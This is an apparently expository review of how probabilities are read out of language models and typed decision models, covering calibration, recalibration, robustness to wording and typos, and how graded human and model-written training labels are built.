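The prompt contains the context and the statement and asks whether the statement is true, yes or no. Instead of letting the model write an answer, the program reads the probabilities of the possible next tokens and adds up the spellings of each answer. Suppose "Yes" and "yes" have a total of 0.48, and "No" and "no" have 0.12. The remaining 0.40 belongs to tokens such as "It" and "Probably", which would begin a longer reply. The readout ignores those and rescales the rest to sum to one:

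$$P(\text{true})=\frac{0.48}{0.48+0.12}=0.80$$

This takes only one pass through the model and can give almost any number between 0 and 1. It requires token probabilities, which some providers of hosted models do not offer.

The 0.40 that the readout ignores can matter. If the likeliest reply beginning with "It" is "It depends on the hour, but probably not", the model's written answer would lean towards no while the readout gives 0.80. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the first-token probabilities of chat-trained models can disagree with the answers they then write. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) reports one reason for this, which is that models that could answer freely sometimes opened with a bullet point, formatting marks or "Answer:". A developer can write the opening of the reply for the model,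 so that the next token has to be the answer. But that may force a choice between two tokens that both had tiny probabilities, so it helps to record the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before rescaling.

The choice of labels matters too, since any probability that goes to "true" or "correct" doesn't count toward "yes".

### Numbers that the model writes

The developer can also ask the model to state a probability. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models to end their answers with a line giving the probability as a percentage, with decimals allowed. One item describes Tomasz, who hikes every weekend and keeps a notebook of bird species. The model must estimate the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%.

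Asking a model to write down a probability works with any model that can write text, takes only a few tokens, and lets the model reason before it answers. The drawback is that the model produces "80" because "80" is a likely continuation, and some numbers are much more common in text than others. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews how people use numbers. People treat multiples of 5 as round, read them as approximate, and choose them when they don't know the exact value. A model that learned from human writing could easily pick up the same habit.

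Direct measurements of round-number clustering on 2026 models are scarce. Jhang cites work by Dai and Wang (2026) on how integers cluster when models report confidence. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, give indirect evidence from 19 models. They showed each model 26 different numbers from 0 to 100, asked for a word or phrase for each, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. Over 150 trials per model, each model gave between 8 and 23 distinct numbers (9 for GPT-5.4 and 15 for GPT-5.5). The answers were coarse partly because the models used few phrases. Petridis and colleagues did not count how many of the distinct numbers were multiples of 5 or 10.

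Asking for several numbers gives answers that look more precise, but the extra digits don't necessarily add information. When Jhang asked GPT-6.1 Sol for five weighted estimates about Tomasz, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. On problems where Bayes' rule gives the correct answer, Jhang found that asking for five weighted estimates instead of five unweighted ones raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Whether the program then used those weights in the average made a difference of only about 0.05 points.

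#### Words such as "likely"

Some systems let the model answer in words and then convert the words to numbers, but people disagree about what the words mean. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which "possible" covered probabilities from 17% to 89%.

Petridis and colleagues asked their 19 models what number each of eleven expressions stands for, and compared the answers with an older synthesis of 20 human studies. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and their answers were almost identical for "impossible" (0), "even chance" (50) and "certain" (100). The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. Models also gave higher numbers than people for "unlikely" and "improbable", and to a lesser extent for "likely" and "probable". So a program that uses a table of human answers to convert a model's "unlikely" into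 a number will usually get a lower number than the model would have given.

The test with numbers and phrases also shows how much error converting a probability into words and back can add. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the original by 4.5 points on average, and the average difference was below 10 points for 12 of the 19 models. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse. Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent, but it made some less consistent. When asked to explain, GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave 50% for "impossible", and at least once gave 90%.

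### Repeated samples

Another way to read out a probability is to sample ten answers to the yes-or-no question from the model and take the share of yeses. This takes ten times as much compute as asking once. If the model answers immediately, the share is only a noisy estimate of the token probability of "yes". When that probability is 0.80, ten samples give eight yeses on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

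The result also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that divides the logits before the softmax. Cook and Song used a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the logits and squares the ratio between the two answers. The 0.80 then becomes

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2}=0.94$$

and all ten answers are yes about 55% of the time, giving an estimate of 1. A model whose "yes" has a probability of 0.95 would usually get the same estimate, so the readout loses most of the difference between the two.

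Sampling makes more sense when the model reasons before answering. The reasoning may settle on an answer before the model gives it, and the token probability then reflects only that line of reasoning, while several runs cover several lines. One can also average the numbers the model writes in different runs. Answers of 80, 70, 85, 80 and 75 average 78, a value the model might never write. But averaging reduces only the random variation between runs, so if every run overestimates traffic, the average will too.

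### Options supplied by the caller

The caller might want a distribution over several options, such as "worse than usual", "about the same" and "lighter than usual". The program can get one in a single pass by assigning the options the letters A, B and C and reading the probabilities of the three letters. Cook and Song found that replacing labels with single letters lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average. They also cite evidence that models give some letters higher probabilities regardless of what the letters stand for. Repeating the question with the options in other orders and averaging the results for each option partly cancels biases toward a letter or a position, but each additional order requires another pass.

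*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a model designed so that the order of the answer options has no effect on their probabilities. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, get a token's position only from position numbers. This model gives all the options of a question the same position numbers and processes each option without access to the others. A later component compares the options without using position information. Reordering the options therefore only reorders their probabilities.

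#### Label length

The alternative to letters is to score each label in full by multiplying its token probabilities, but long labels tend to get lower scores because every extra token lowers the product. To compensate, many programs average the logarithms of the token probabilities. Suppose the label "worse" is one token with probability 0.30, and "no worse than usual" is four tokens whose probabilities multiply to 0.10. Rescaling these scores to sum to 1 gives "worse" 0.75. Averaging the logarithms replaces 0.10 with its fourth root, 0.56, so "worse" gets only 0.35 after rescaling, and "no worse than usual" becomes the favored answer even though the token probabilities are the same.

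*When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (Rasmussen and Qin, 2026) compared summed and averaged token scores in models that sort sentences from medical abstracts into five categories, whose names are three to five tokens long. With summed scores, ECE averaged about 0.10 for BioMistral and 0.24 for an instruction-tuned Mistral. With averaged scores, it was 0.29 for BioMistral and 0.10 for the instruction-tuned Mistral, which reversed their ranking. The ranking also reversed on the Brier and log scores, while accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points.

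The reversal is probably partly due to averaging, which divides the scores by three to five. This shrinks the differences between scores and pulls the probabilities together, which helps an overconfident model but makes a well-calibrated one underconfident. Rasmussen and Qin did not recalibrate the averaged scores, so they don't know whether the reversal would persist if they did. Summed scores at least have a clear meaning, since rescaling them gives the model's own probabilities for the five label strings.

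Scoring full labels can be slow when there are many of them. Cook and Song skip every token that the earlier tokens of a label already determine. For example, if only one label begins with "lost", they skip the rest of that label. On their three datasets with the most labels, this removed 88% to 96% of the steps, and performance was about the same.

### A side-by-side comparison

Cook and Song ran all these readouts on the same open models and five classification datasets with 3 to 151 labels. They measured confidence in the label the model chose, which differs slightly from judging a given statement. The table shows averages over nine models. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

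| Readout | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage written after the answer | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Phrase such as "very confident" | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Share of ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| "True" or "false" token, asked about the answer | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Full labels, summed | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
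| Single letters | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 | 0.266 |

Token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than any estimate the model writes. Phrases such as "very confident" have the lowest ECE, but uninformative estimates can do well on that measure. Cook and Song decided in advance that "very confident" means 80%, so a model that gets 72% of a dataset right and says "very confident" every time has an ECE of 0.08. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor separation, so for most purposes token probabilities are the better starting point where they are available. Cook and Song used one prompt per readout and dataset, and other prompts could change the ranking of the readouts.

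### Typed decision models

On September 15, 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, a hosted model that returns only probabilities. The caller sends a text, one or more questions and the allowed answers, and gets back a distribution over those answers. Tang and Zheng call such systems typed decision models. Unlike an ordinary classifier, they accept new answer options with every request. A question to Jev can be a choice among named options, a score on an ordered scale, or a yes-or-no question, which TypeSafe calls a "noul". The highway statement would be a noul, and Jev would return the probability of yes.

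TypeSafe says that Jev has a new architecture, is "neither small nor an LLM", and was trained with a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. TypeSafe has not published the architecture, training data or reward, so outsiders can't check these claims. It charges $0.042 per million input tokens and reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. Its own evaluation compares Jev with the average answer of two leading language models, so it doesn't show how often Jev is right.

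Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers by outside researchers from the first nine days after the release. Most of the papers that timed Jev found median response times between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds, and several found that it cost tens to hundreds of times less than the strongest language models. On harder tests it was less accurate than those models, for example by 5.8 points on a test about contracts and 14.6 points on one about judging answers.

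So far there is no sign that the typed readout itself improves accuracy. Testing this requires comparing it with ordinary label probabilities, ideally from the same underlying model, and only five of the 27 papers that evaluated a model did so. In one, both readouts had an accuracy of 0.761 after the same training. In another, a model trained to write its answers reached an AUROC of 0.950 when researchers read its label tokens, compared with 0.974 for the average of three typed versions. The difference was not statistically significant. Training and the underlying model seem to matter more than the readout.

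Cook and Song's results also show that a developer with a graphics card can get close to Jev without training anything. On their five datasets, Jev had an accuracy of 0.788, an AUROC of 0.801 and an ECE of 0.086. The same measures were 0.798, 0.772 and 0.196 for Gemma 4 31B, an open model read through option letters, and 0.751, 0.793 and 0.053 for the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B with its best readout for calibration. Cook and Song picked these readouts after seeing the results, which favors the open models, but only a little.

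#### Jev's smallest and largest probabilities

Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals. Tang and Zheng report a study of crash records in which its 2.4 million answers ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, with no zeros. The firm that had to distinguish a failure probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001 could not use Jev, because it would return 0.01 for both. In multiple-choice questions, Jev does give zeros to losing options. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found that about three quarters of its multiple-choice answers gave one option exactly 1.00.

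They used those answers to test TypeSafe's statement that outcomes with probability 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time". The test set consisted of short requests to a voice assistant, each with five possible intents. Of the answers given a probability of 1.00, 724 of 728 were right in Portuguese and 776 of 780 in English. The 95% interval for the Portuguese accuracy runs from 98.6% to 99.85%, so the statement is false if taken literally. But 1.00 is a rounded figure that covers any probability from 0.995 up, and the results are compatible with that.

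#### Names of the options

Typed models read the names of the options as well as their descriptions, and a misleading name can outweigh the description. Tang and Zheng report a test in which researchers swapped the names "yes" and "no" but left the descriptions in place. Jev's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581, not far above guessing. Antunes and colleagues cite an independent comparison in which a similar swap changed about half of Jev's answers. The output is still a valid distribution after the swap, so the program gets no warning. Developers can test for this effect by giving the options neutral names and checking whether the probabilities change.

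The type of question also affects calibration. In one paper that Tang and Zheng reviewed, asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option and rescaling the answers gave much better calibration than asking it to choose among the options.

### Recalibration

If the estimates are too extreme or too timid in a consistent way, a correction fitted on a few hundred labeled examples can help. Temperature scaling is the simplest. It divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

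$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together and a $T$ below 1 moves them apart. The user picks the $T$ that gives the best log score on labeled examples that played no part in training. For a true-or-false statement, the formula divides the log-odds by $T$:

$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-L/T}},\qquad L=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a model estimates 0.95 for each of 100 propositions, and 80 of them are true. The log-odds of 0.95 are 2.94 and those of 0.80 are 1.39, so the best $T$ is 2.94 / 1.39 = 2.12. The same $T$ turns an estimate of 0.99 into 0.90, 0.60 into 0.55 and 0.05 into 0.20, and leaves 0.50 unchanged. The estimates stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

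The gains can be large. Brom and Weigang tested a version of Laya, an open typed decision model, that was badly underconfident in English. A temperature of 0.40 cut its ECE from 0.232 to 0.022. In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) read option letters from open models they had trained on 13 million decisions, and needed temperatures of only 1.02 to 1.11.

Temperature scaling can't fix estimates that are all too high, because it moves estimates on either side of 0.5 in opposite directions. Platt scaling adds a shift:

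$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(aL+b)}}$$

With $b=0$ and $a=1/T$, this is temperature scaling. With $a=1$ and $b=-1$, it lowers every estimate, for example from 0.80 to 0.60 and from 0.50 to 0.27. Adjusting both $a$ and $b$ can be useful, as in the crash study in Tang and Zheng's review. By Jev's probabilities, 4.8% of the labels should have applied, but human coders found that 2.7% did. The calibration slope, which corresponds to $a$, was 1.63, and a slope above 1 means that the estimates were not spread out enough. Recalibration reduced the calibration error on new data by a factor of 3.3.

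Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher estimate should never map to a lower probability. Suppose a model gives estimates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to ten propositions each, and the shares that are true are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The middle two shares are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both their joint share, 0.4. The corrected estimates are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. This can repair a distortion of almost any shape, but it needs more data than fitting one or two numbers, and it makes some different estimates identical. If none of the propositions in the lowest group is true, the method maps that group's estimate to 0, and the log score gives an infinite penalty if a later proposition with that estimate is true.

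Rounding limits all three methods. An estimate of exactly 1.00 has infinite log-odds, so dividing them by $T$ leaves the estimate unchanged. For this reason, Brom and Weigang evaluated Jev without correcting its estimates. Isotonic regression could replace 1.00 with the observed 0.9945, but no method can recover differences among answers that Jev rounded to the same value.

### One model, different errors

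A correction fitted on one kind of question may be wrong for another. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested six typed decision models on questions whose answers follow from stated rules. In one task, the model sets the priority of a customer's message. The rule gives 0 to 2 points for urgency, one more if the customer is angry and one more for a gold or enterprise account, for a maximum of 4. A message from an angry enterprise customer who wants to change the email address on file gets a 3. Programs generate the messages from templates, so the correct answer is certain and no model has seen the items in training.

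Almost every model was miscalibrated on almost every question, and the direction varied. The English version of Laya needed a temperature of 5.04 on ticket priority but 0.71 on sorting emails by type of attack. Applied to a two-way estimate of 0.80, the first temperature gives 0.57 and the second 0.88. Jev was underconfident on ticket priority and on detecting phishing emails, with temperatures of 0.66 and 0.21, but overconfident when it had to say whether a message was harmless or some kind of attack on an AI assistant. (Sharma and colleagues could fit temperatures to Jev's rounded answers because they floored probabilities at 0.0001 in the log score, so the exact values may depend on that floor.)

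Averaging over questions can hide calibration errors in particular subject areas or benchmarks. Yan and Guo found that a single temperature lowered the ECE of their models overall but raised it in some subject areas. In one paper that Tang and Zheng reviewed, Jev's ECE was 0.047 when the researchers pooled several benchmarks, but the median ECE across individual benchmarks was 0.168. Averaging may also be why studies of Jev disagree, since Brom and Weigang cite one that found it well calibrated on 37 datasets.

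In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues deleted the line that gives the customer's account type, which left two priority levels equally likely. A good estimator would give each a probability of about 0.5. Jev gave its top level 0.89 on average, while the three versions of Kev, an open family of typed models, gave theirs between 0.28 and 0.51. Jev was therefore underconfident when the context settled the answer and overconfident when it did not, and no single temperature can correct both errors.

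Miscalibrated probabilities can severely affect decisions. If a missed phishing email costs as much as 20 false alarms, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to flag any email whose probability of being phishing exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev favored the correct answer, yes or no, for over 98% of emails. But it was so underconfident that it also gave nearly all legitimate emails a probability above 4.8%, and the policy flagged 498 of 500 emails. On ticket priority, with underrating twice as costly as overrating, choosing the level with the lowest expected cost doubled the cost of Jev's decisions compared with taking its top answer. The same method lowered the cost for the middle-sized Kev model, whose top answers were often wrong.

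### Sensitivity to wording

Sharma and colleagues also reworded the priority rule in several ways without changing its meaning. Jev, the most accurate model on this question, got between 71% and 95% of the tickets right depending on the wording. That 24-point range is twice the gap between the two larger Kev models. Accuracy varied by 12 to 18 points in the Kev family and by 25 points in Qwen 3.5 9B, an ordinary language model that the researchers read through option letters, so the problem isn't limited to typed models.

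The questions were clear and answerable, since a small classifier that the researchers trained on similar tickets got every one right. However, the classifier never saw the wording of the rule and only had to learn a pattern in templated text, which is much easier than applying a rule from its description.

Rasmussen and Qin saw similar swings in a different setting. Switching between two prompts changed the average accuracy of their three models by 3 to 18 points and changed which model was most accurate. A recalibration is therefore specific to both the model and the prompt, so anyone who improves the prompt should refit it.

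### Noisy text

Many programs act on an answer only if its probability exceeds a threshold, and pass the rest to a person. Brom and Weigang studied thresholds meant to ensure that at least 95% or 99% of accepted answers are right. The obvious rule, taking the lowest threshold that meets the target on a set of labeled examples, fails about half the time when the target is demanding enough to matter. Accuracy at that threshold only just meets the target on those examples, so on new cases it is as likely to fall below the target as above it.

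A more cautious rule, Learn then Test, starts with the highest threshold and lowers it until a statistical test can no longer rule out that the true accuracy is below the target. Brom and Weigang counted a rule as reliable if it missed the target for no more than 5% of the possible sets of labeled examples. The obvious rule failed that standard in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test met it in all 190, but passed more cases to a person.

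That guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labeled ones. Brom and Weigang tested this by choosing thresholds for a 95% target on clean requests and applying them to requests with typing errors. In one condition, they put errors into 10% of the words, swapped some neighboring words and removed punctuation and accents. Jev's overall accuracy in English fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%, but the accepted answers missed the target for 75% of the sets of labeled examples, compared with none on clean text. In Portuguese, they missed it for 15% of the sets. A version of Laya trained on clean requests lost about 3 points of accuracy in each language and missed the target nearly every time. A loss of one or two points is enough to miss the target because the threshold keeps the accuracy of accepted answers only slightly above 95%. Learn then Test did no better than less strict rules here.

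Changing the language had a similar effect. With a threshold chosen on English requests, Jev met the 95% target in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional varieties.

Deliberately chosen typos changed even answers that the trained Laya model gave with high confidence. Brom and Weigang searched for the single typo that would most reduce the probability of the model's answer. One typo changed the answer for 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. Across all the answers they changed, the median probability before the typo was 0.9999. In an English example, the model classified "open temperature" as a weather query with probability 0.9993, but classified "open temprature" as a request to play music. They did not try this attack on Jev.

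When Brom and Weigang added random errors to half of Laya's training examples, its accuracy on noisy Portuguese requests rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, recovering about half the accuracy lost to noise. Its accuracy on clean requests did not measurably fall. Brom and Weigang recommend choosing thresholds on text like what the system will receive, including typing errors.

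## Where the training labels come from: human judgments and model-written estimates

Recalibration takes a few hundred labeled examples, but training a model to judge new propositions takes tens of thousands, each with a probability as its label. For most everyday propositions, researchers get these labels from people or from other language models.

### Asking people for probabilities

The main human-labeled dataset for this task is Uncertain Natural Language Inference (UNLI). Chen and colleagues made it by relabeling 61,597 pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which contains about 570,000 pairs of short sentences, each labeled as entailed (implied), neutral or contradicted. They used 55,517 pairs for training, 3,040 for development and 3,040 for the final test. Most of the pairs are neutral, the label that gives the least information about probability.

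Raters' probabilities also vary within the other two categories, entailment and contradiction. SNLI labels "A man takes a picture" as entailed by a description of a man in a white shirt taking a picture, and raters gave it 100%. SNLI gives the same label to the proposition that a boy hitting a ball with a bat is playing in a baseball game, but raters gave that only 78%. Among the contradicted pairs, raters gave 0% to the proposition that a man lying on a platform outdoors is napping on his couch, but 50% to the proposition that a celebrating wrestler is undefeated.

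Raters saw five pairs at a time, each with its own slider, and adjusted each rating in light of the other four. The slider had 10,000 steps, and a logistic function turned its position $x$ into a probability:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-5000)}}$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the curve steeper. Chen and colleagues chose separate values for the lower and upper halves after pilot tests. The curve leaves more room for fine distinctions near 0 and 1, because people care more about the difference between 0% and 1% than about the difference between 50% and 51%.

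The smallest labels are hard to take literally, though. The label is 0.00000029 for the proposition that a race car sitting in the pits is going fast, and 0.0005, about 1,700 times as large, for the proposition that a cluttered table is neat and clean. By the formula above, the race car's label requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.003 in the lower half. At that steepness, moving the slider a tenth of its length below the middle lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.05. The ratio between the two labels probably reflects how close to the end people dragged the slider, rather than what they believed about race cars and tables.

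To find reliable raters, Chen and colleagues tested candidates on ten pairs. Seven came from *Book of Odds*, a book of statistics about everyday life, and three had obvious answers, such as a tossed coin coming up heads. For the coin, they accepted any answer from 0.375 to 0.625. The forty people who passed rated the whole dataset. Two of them rated each pair, a third was added if the first two were more than 2,000 slider steps apart, and the label is the average of their probabilities. If one rater gives 0.01 and the other gives 0.000001, the label is about 0.005, so a small label depends almost entirely on the higher estimate.

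Despite these problems, a model learned more from graded labels than from categories. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the UNLI training pairs, and its estimates correlated with the test labels at 0.63. When they instead trained it on the roughly 500,000 SNLI pairs outside UNLI, they labeled each pair with the average UNLI probability for its category (0.93 for entailed, 0.43 for neutral and 0.02 for contradicted). The correlation was only 0.50, even with nine times as many examples. Training on the category averages first and then on the UNLI labels gave 0.66.

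A model that saw only the propositions, without their contexts, still reached 0.41. Some of that may come from quirks in how SNLI's sentences were written, but some is legitimate, because a detailed proposition, such as that a man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium, is improbable in almost any context.

Jiang and colleagues also isolated the value of the graded labels by adding UNLI labels to the training of ordinary three-way classifiers. The classifiers' training data already included the same sentence pairs, so only the labels were new. The average gap between the classifier's probabilities and the shares of people choosing each category fell from 18.3 to 17.4 percentage points for a smaller model and from 16.1 to 15.0 for a larger one.

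### Beating the human benchmark

Chen and colleagues also collected three more ratings for each development pair from the same pool of people, making sure that nobody rated a pair twice. The averages of the new ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.727 with the labels. Wang and colleagues use this correlation as the human benchmark, and every model they trained scored above 0.80 on UNLI.

That doesn't show that the models judge probabilities better than people do. Each human average comes from only two or three raters, so both sets of averages contain errors, which lower the correlation between them. A model's estimates can be free of that noise. If the two sets have independent errors of equal size, a model that always gave the average rating of a very large crowd would correlate with the labels at about $\sqrt{0.727}=0.85$. The best of Wang and colleagues' models, at 0.813, is between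 the benchmark and 0.85. Scores much above 0.85 would suggest that a model had learned the habits of these forty raters.

### What disagreement means

Suppose half the raters give a statement 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so that its label is 0.5. If some raters were careless, the remedy is to collect more ratings and discard the bad ones. If the statement is ambiguous, 0.5 may be wrong on either reading. If the raters read it the same way but have different beliefs about the world, 0.5 may be a reasonable summary of what people know, though few raters would give it as their own answer.

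Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that carelessness often can't explain why raters disagree. The disagreements persisted as they collected more ratings and varied how much context the raters saw. The uncertainty in the models of the time also didn't match the disagreement among people. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski concluded that models should have to predict the whole distribution of human judgments.

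Ambiguity explains at least some of these cases. Wang and colleagues reprint an item from that study whose context is that Babe Ruth's record of 60 home runs in one season stood until 1961. The proposition is that Ruth hit 60 home runs in his lifetime. He hit 714, so the proposition is true if "60" means at least 60 and false if it means exactly 60. Knowing more about baseball would not settle which meaning the writer intended.

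Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 votes per item for a dataset called ChaosNLI. With 100 votes, the estimated share choosing a category has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 29 points for three votes. ChaosNLI can't show how common disagreement is in ordinary inference data, because its two parts with the standard three categories include only items on which exactly three of the five original raters had agreed.

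ChaosNLI became the main test case for an argument about how to score models. Evaluators usually count a model's answer as correct if it matches the category most people chose, which has the same drawback as rounding probabilistic labels to 0 or 1. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose "neutral" and 40 choose "entailed" on every item in a test. A model that gives these categories probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 matches the votes exactly but has an expected calibration error of 0.4 under this scoring, while a model that gives "neutral" a probability of 1 has an error of 0.

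In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue from theory and ChaosNLI data that evaluators should not measure calibration against the majority label when people inherently disagree. They propose comparing the model's probabilities with the human votes on each item instead. Their three measures compare the share given to each category, the ranking of the categories, and the overall uncertainty. In the example, the model that gives 0.6 and 0.4 scores perfectly on all three.

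UNLI's averages don't have the problem that Baan and colleagues describe, since averaging never turns a 60–40 split into a certainty. But the averages don't show how the individual judgments were distributed.

Vote shares have a different weakness as training labels, because they don't give the probability of the proposition. If a man is singing into a microphone, annotators might all vote "neutral" on both "he is on stage" (84% in UNLI) and "he is in a bar" (14%), giving the two propositions identical vote shares. Jiang and colleagues turned votes into one number by averaging them, counting "entailed" as 1, "neutral" as 0.2 and "contradicted" as 0. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, these averages had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with UNLI-style labels, so two or three graded ratings put the items in much the same order as a hundred votes.

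The conversion depends on the value chosen for "neutral". An item with votes split evenly between "entailed" and "neutral" gets 0.60 if "neutral" counts as 0.2, but 0.71 if it counts as 0.43, the average neutral label in UNLI's training set.

The choice of raters can also unintentionally remove reasonable disagreement. When Jiang and colleagues collected graded ratings of whether sources support claims from Wikipedia, they kept only workers whose ratings correlated above 0.6 with those of other workers. This rule probably removed careless workers, since those who took more time tended to agree more with the others. But it would also remove someone who consistently interpreted the claims in a less common but defensible way, and the remaining ratings would then make the claims look clearer than they are.

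### ProbCOPA: more raters and clearer items

Kamath and colleagues object to UNLI's averages because each covers so few people, and because earlier work had found ratings of SNLI items clustering around two separate values. Their dataset, ProbCOPA, has 210 items, including the highway example, with 25 to 30 raters each. They built it from an older test in which people choose the more plausible of two effects of an event, and made each effect a separate proposition. Given a drought, for example, one proposition is that the crops perished and another is that the water became contaminated. The 328 raters did five practice items first and had a guide to the rating scale (66 to 84 was "likely").

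ProbCOPA's average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the first new group and 0.97 with those of a group that answered a differently worded question. UNLI's figure was 0.73, and more than half of the gap comes from its having fewer raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates the reliability of an average to the number of ratings in it, ProbCOPA averages from groups of three would correlate at only about 0.84.

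Carefully chosen items may also reduce disagreement over meaning. For every item in ProbCOPA, the ratings were statistically compatible with a single peak, but a test on fewer than 30 ratings can easily miss a small second peak. Raters also took longer over items on which they disagreed more (a correlation of 0.31), which suggests that the disagreement came from hard items rather than random clicking.

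Kamath and colleagues then asked eight reasoning models from 2025, which write out their reasoning before they answer, for 30 ratings of each item. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their median ratings were close to people's for very likely and very unlikely propositions, but they seldom gave ratings in the middle of the scale, though GPT-5 did so more often than the others.

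The models' ratings also varied much less than people's. With Gemini 3 Pro, this was true of every item. Raising the sampling temperature didn't solve this, because models often began to produce endless random tokens before their ratings became as varied as people's. Having the models answer as different kinds of people had little effect, and more reasoning effort did not significantly change their median ratings. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought the distribution closer to the human one, but ratings from a new group of people were still much closer.

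A good estimator should give nearly the same number each time, so the lack of variation is not necessarily a fault. Thirty answers from one model are more like repeated answers from one person than a survey of thirty people. The lack of variation does matter if the aim is to predict how opinions differ. The shortage of estimates near 0.5 is a bigger problem for anyone who wants models to write training labels. It doesn't prove that the models are wrong about particular items, since people disagreed about those items too. But a student model trained on such labels will see few examples near 0.5, even if many propositions deserve that estimate.

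### Asking several models and a judge

Wang and colleagues wanted more varied training data than UNLI's short scene descriptions, so they used two other inference datasets, ANLI and WANLI. Those examples are harder and often longer but have only category labels, so the team had language models estimate the probabilities.

Four open models estimated each probability: Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ-32B, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Llama 3.3 70B. The models were prompted to reason with background knowledge, such as statistics and common practices, and then to give a number "as fine-grained as possible", such as 0.0653. The program measured disagreement as the difference between the largest and smallest estimates, and kept the estimates unchanged if it was small. Wang and colleagues had found on UNLI that estimates were closer to the human labels when the models agreed.

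If the discrepancy was high, another language model acted as a judge. It received the context, the proposition and the four lines of reasoning, and gave each line of reasoning a confidence score between 0 and 1. Some of the models produced long, winding reasoning, so the program summarized it first to avoid confusing the judge.

The final label is a mixture of the estimates. The program turns each estimate into a narrow distribution centered on that number (the next section describes how) and gives the distribution for estimate $k$ a weight that depends on its confidence score $c_k$:

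$$\pi_k=\frac{c_k^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose three models estimate the probability of worse traffic after the highway accident at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the judge gives them confidence scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. The weights then depend on the power $\alpha$ as follows.

| $\alpha$ | Weight of 0.9 | Weight of 0.8 | Weight of 0.3 | Mean of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
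| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

With a power of 0, the judge has no influence. As the power grows, the label approaches the estimate that the judge rates highest, and Wang and colleagues use this to make the labels sharper. The student learns from the whole mixture, not just its mean. With a power of 2, for instance, the label has a large peak around 0.8 to 0.9 and a small one at 0.3, so it keeps some of the disagreement that a single average would hide.

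All of this relies on the judge recognizing good reasoning about probabilities. Its prompt includes the instruction to "think like a human" and seven example pairs with their probabilities. In one, three men in white shirts and hats are pounding on drums, and the probability that they are brothers is given as 0.00000027, or about one in 3.7 million. Plenty of bands include brothers, so the true figure is probably at least thousands of times higher. This looks like the same effect as with UNLI's race car, where a label that small probably meant little more than "very unlikely", but the prompt presents the number to the judge as a probability to imitate.

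### Ranking by pairwise comparison

Wang and colleagues first tried something that sounds easier. They had models compare pairs of items and built the labels from the results.

The comparisons used neutral items from the UNLI test set. The model compared two items at a time, each with its own context, and chose the one whose proposition was more probable. The program ran each pair in both orders and recorded a draw if the two answers conflicted. TrueSkill, a rating system for players of competitive games, treated each item as a player. It gave each item an estimated strength and an uncertainty, and updated both after every comparison. A formula then turned these ratings into scores between 0 and 1.

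For both models tested, scores from comparisons agreed less well with human labels than the same model's direct estimates did. The Spearman correlations were 0.642 for comparisons and 0.687 for direct estimates with one model, and 0.699 and 0.741 with the other. The models picked the right item in only about 76% of the comparisons.

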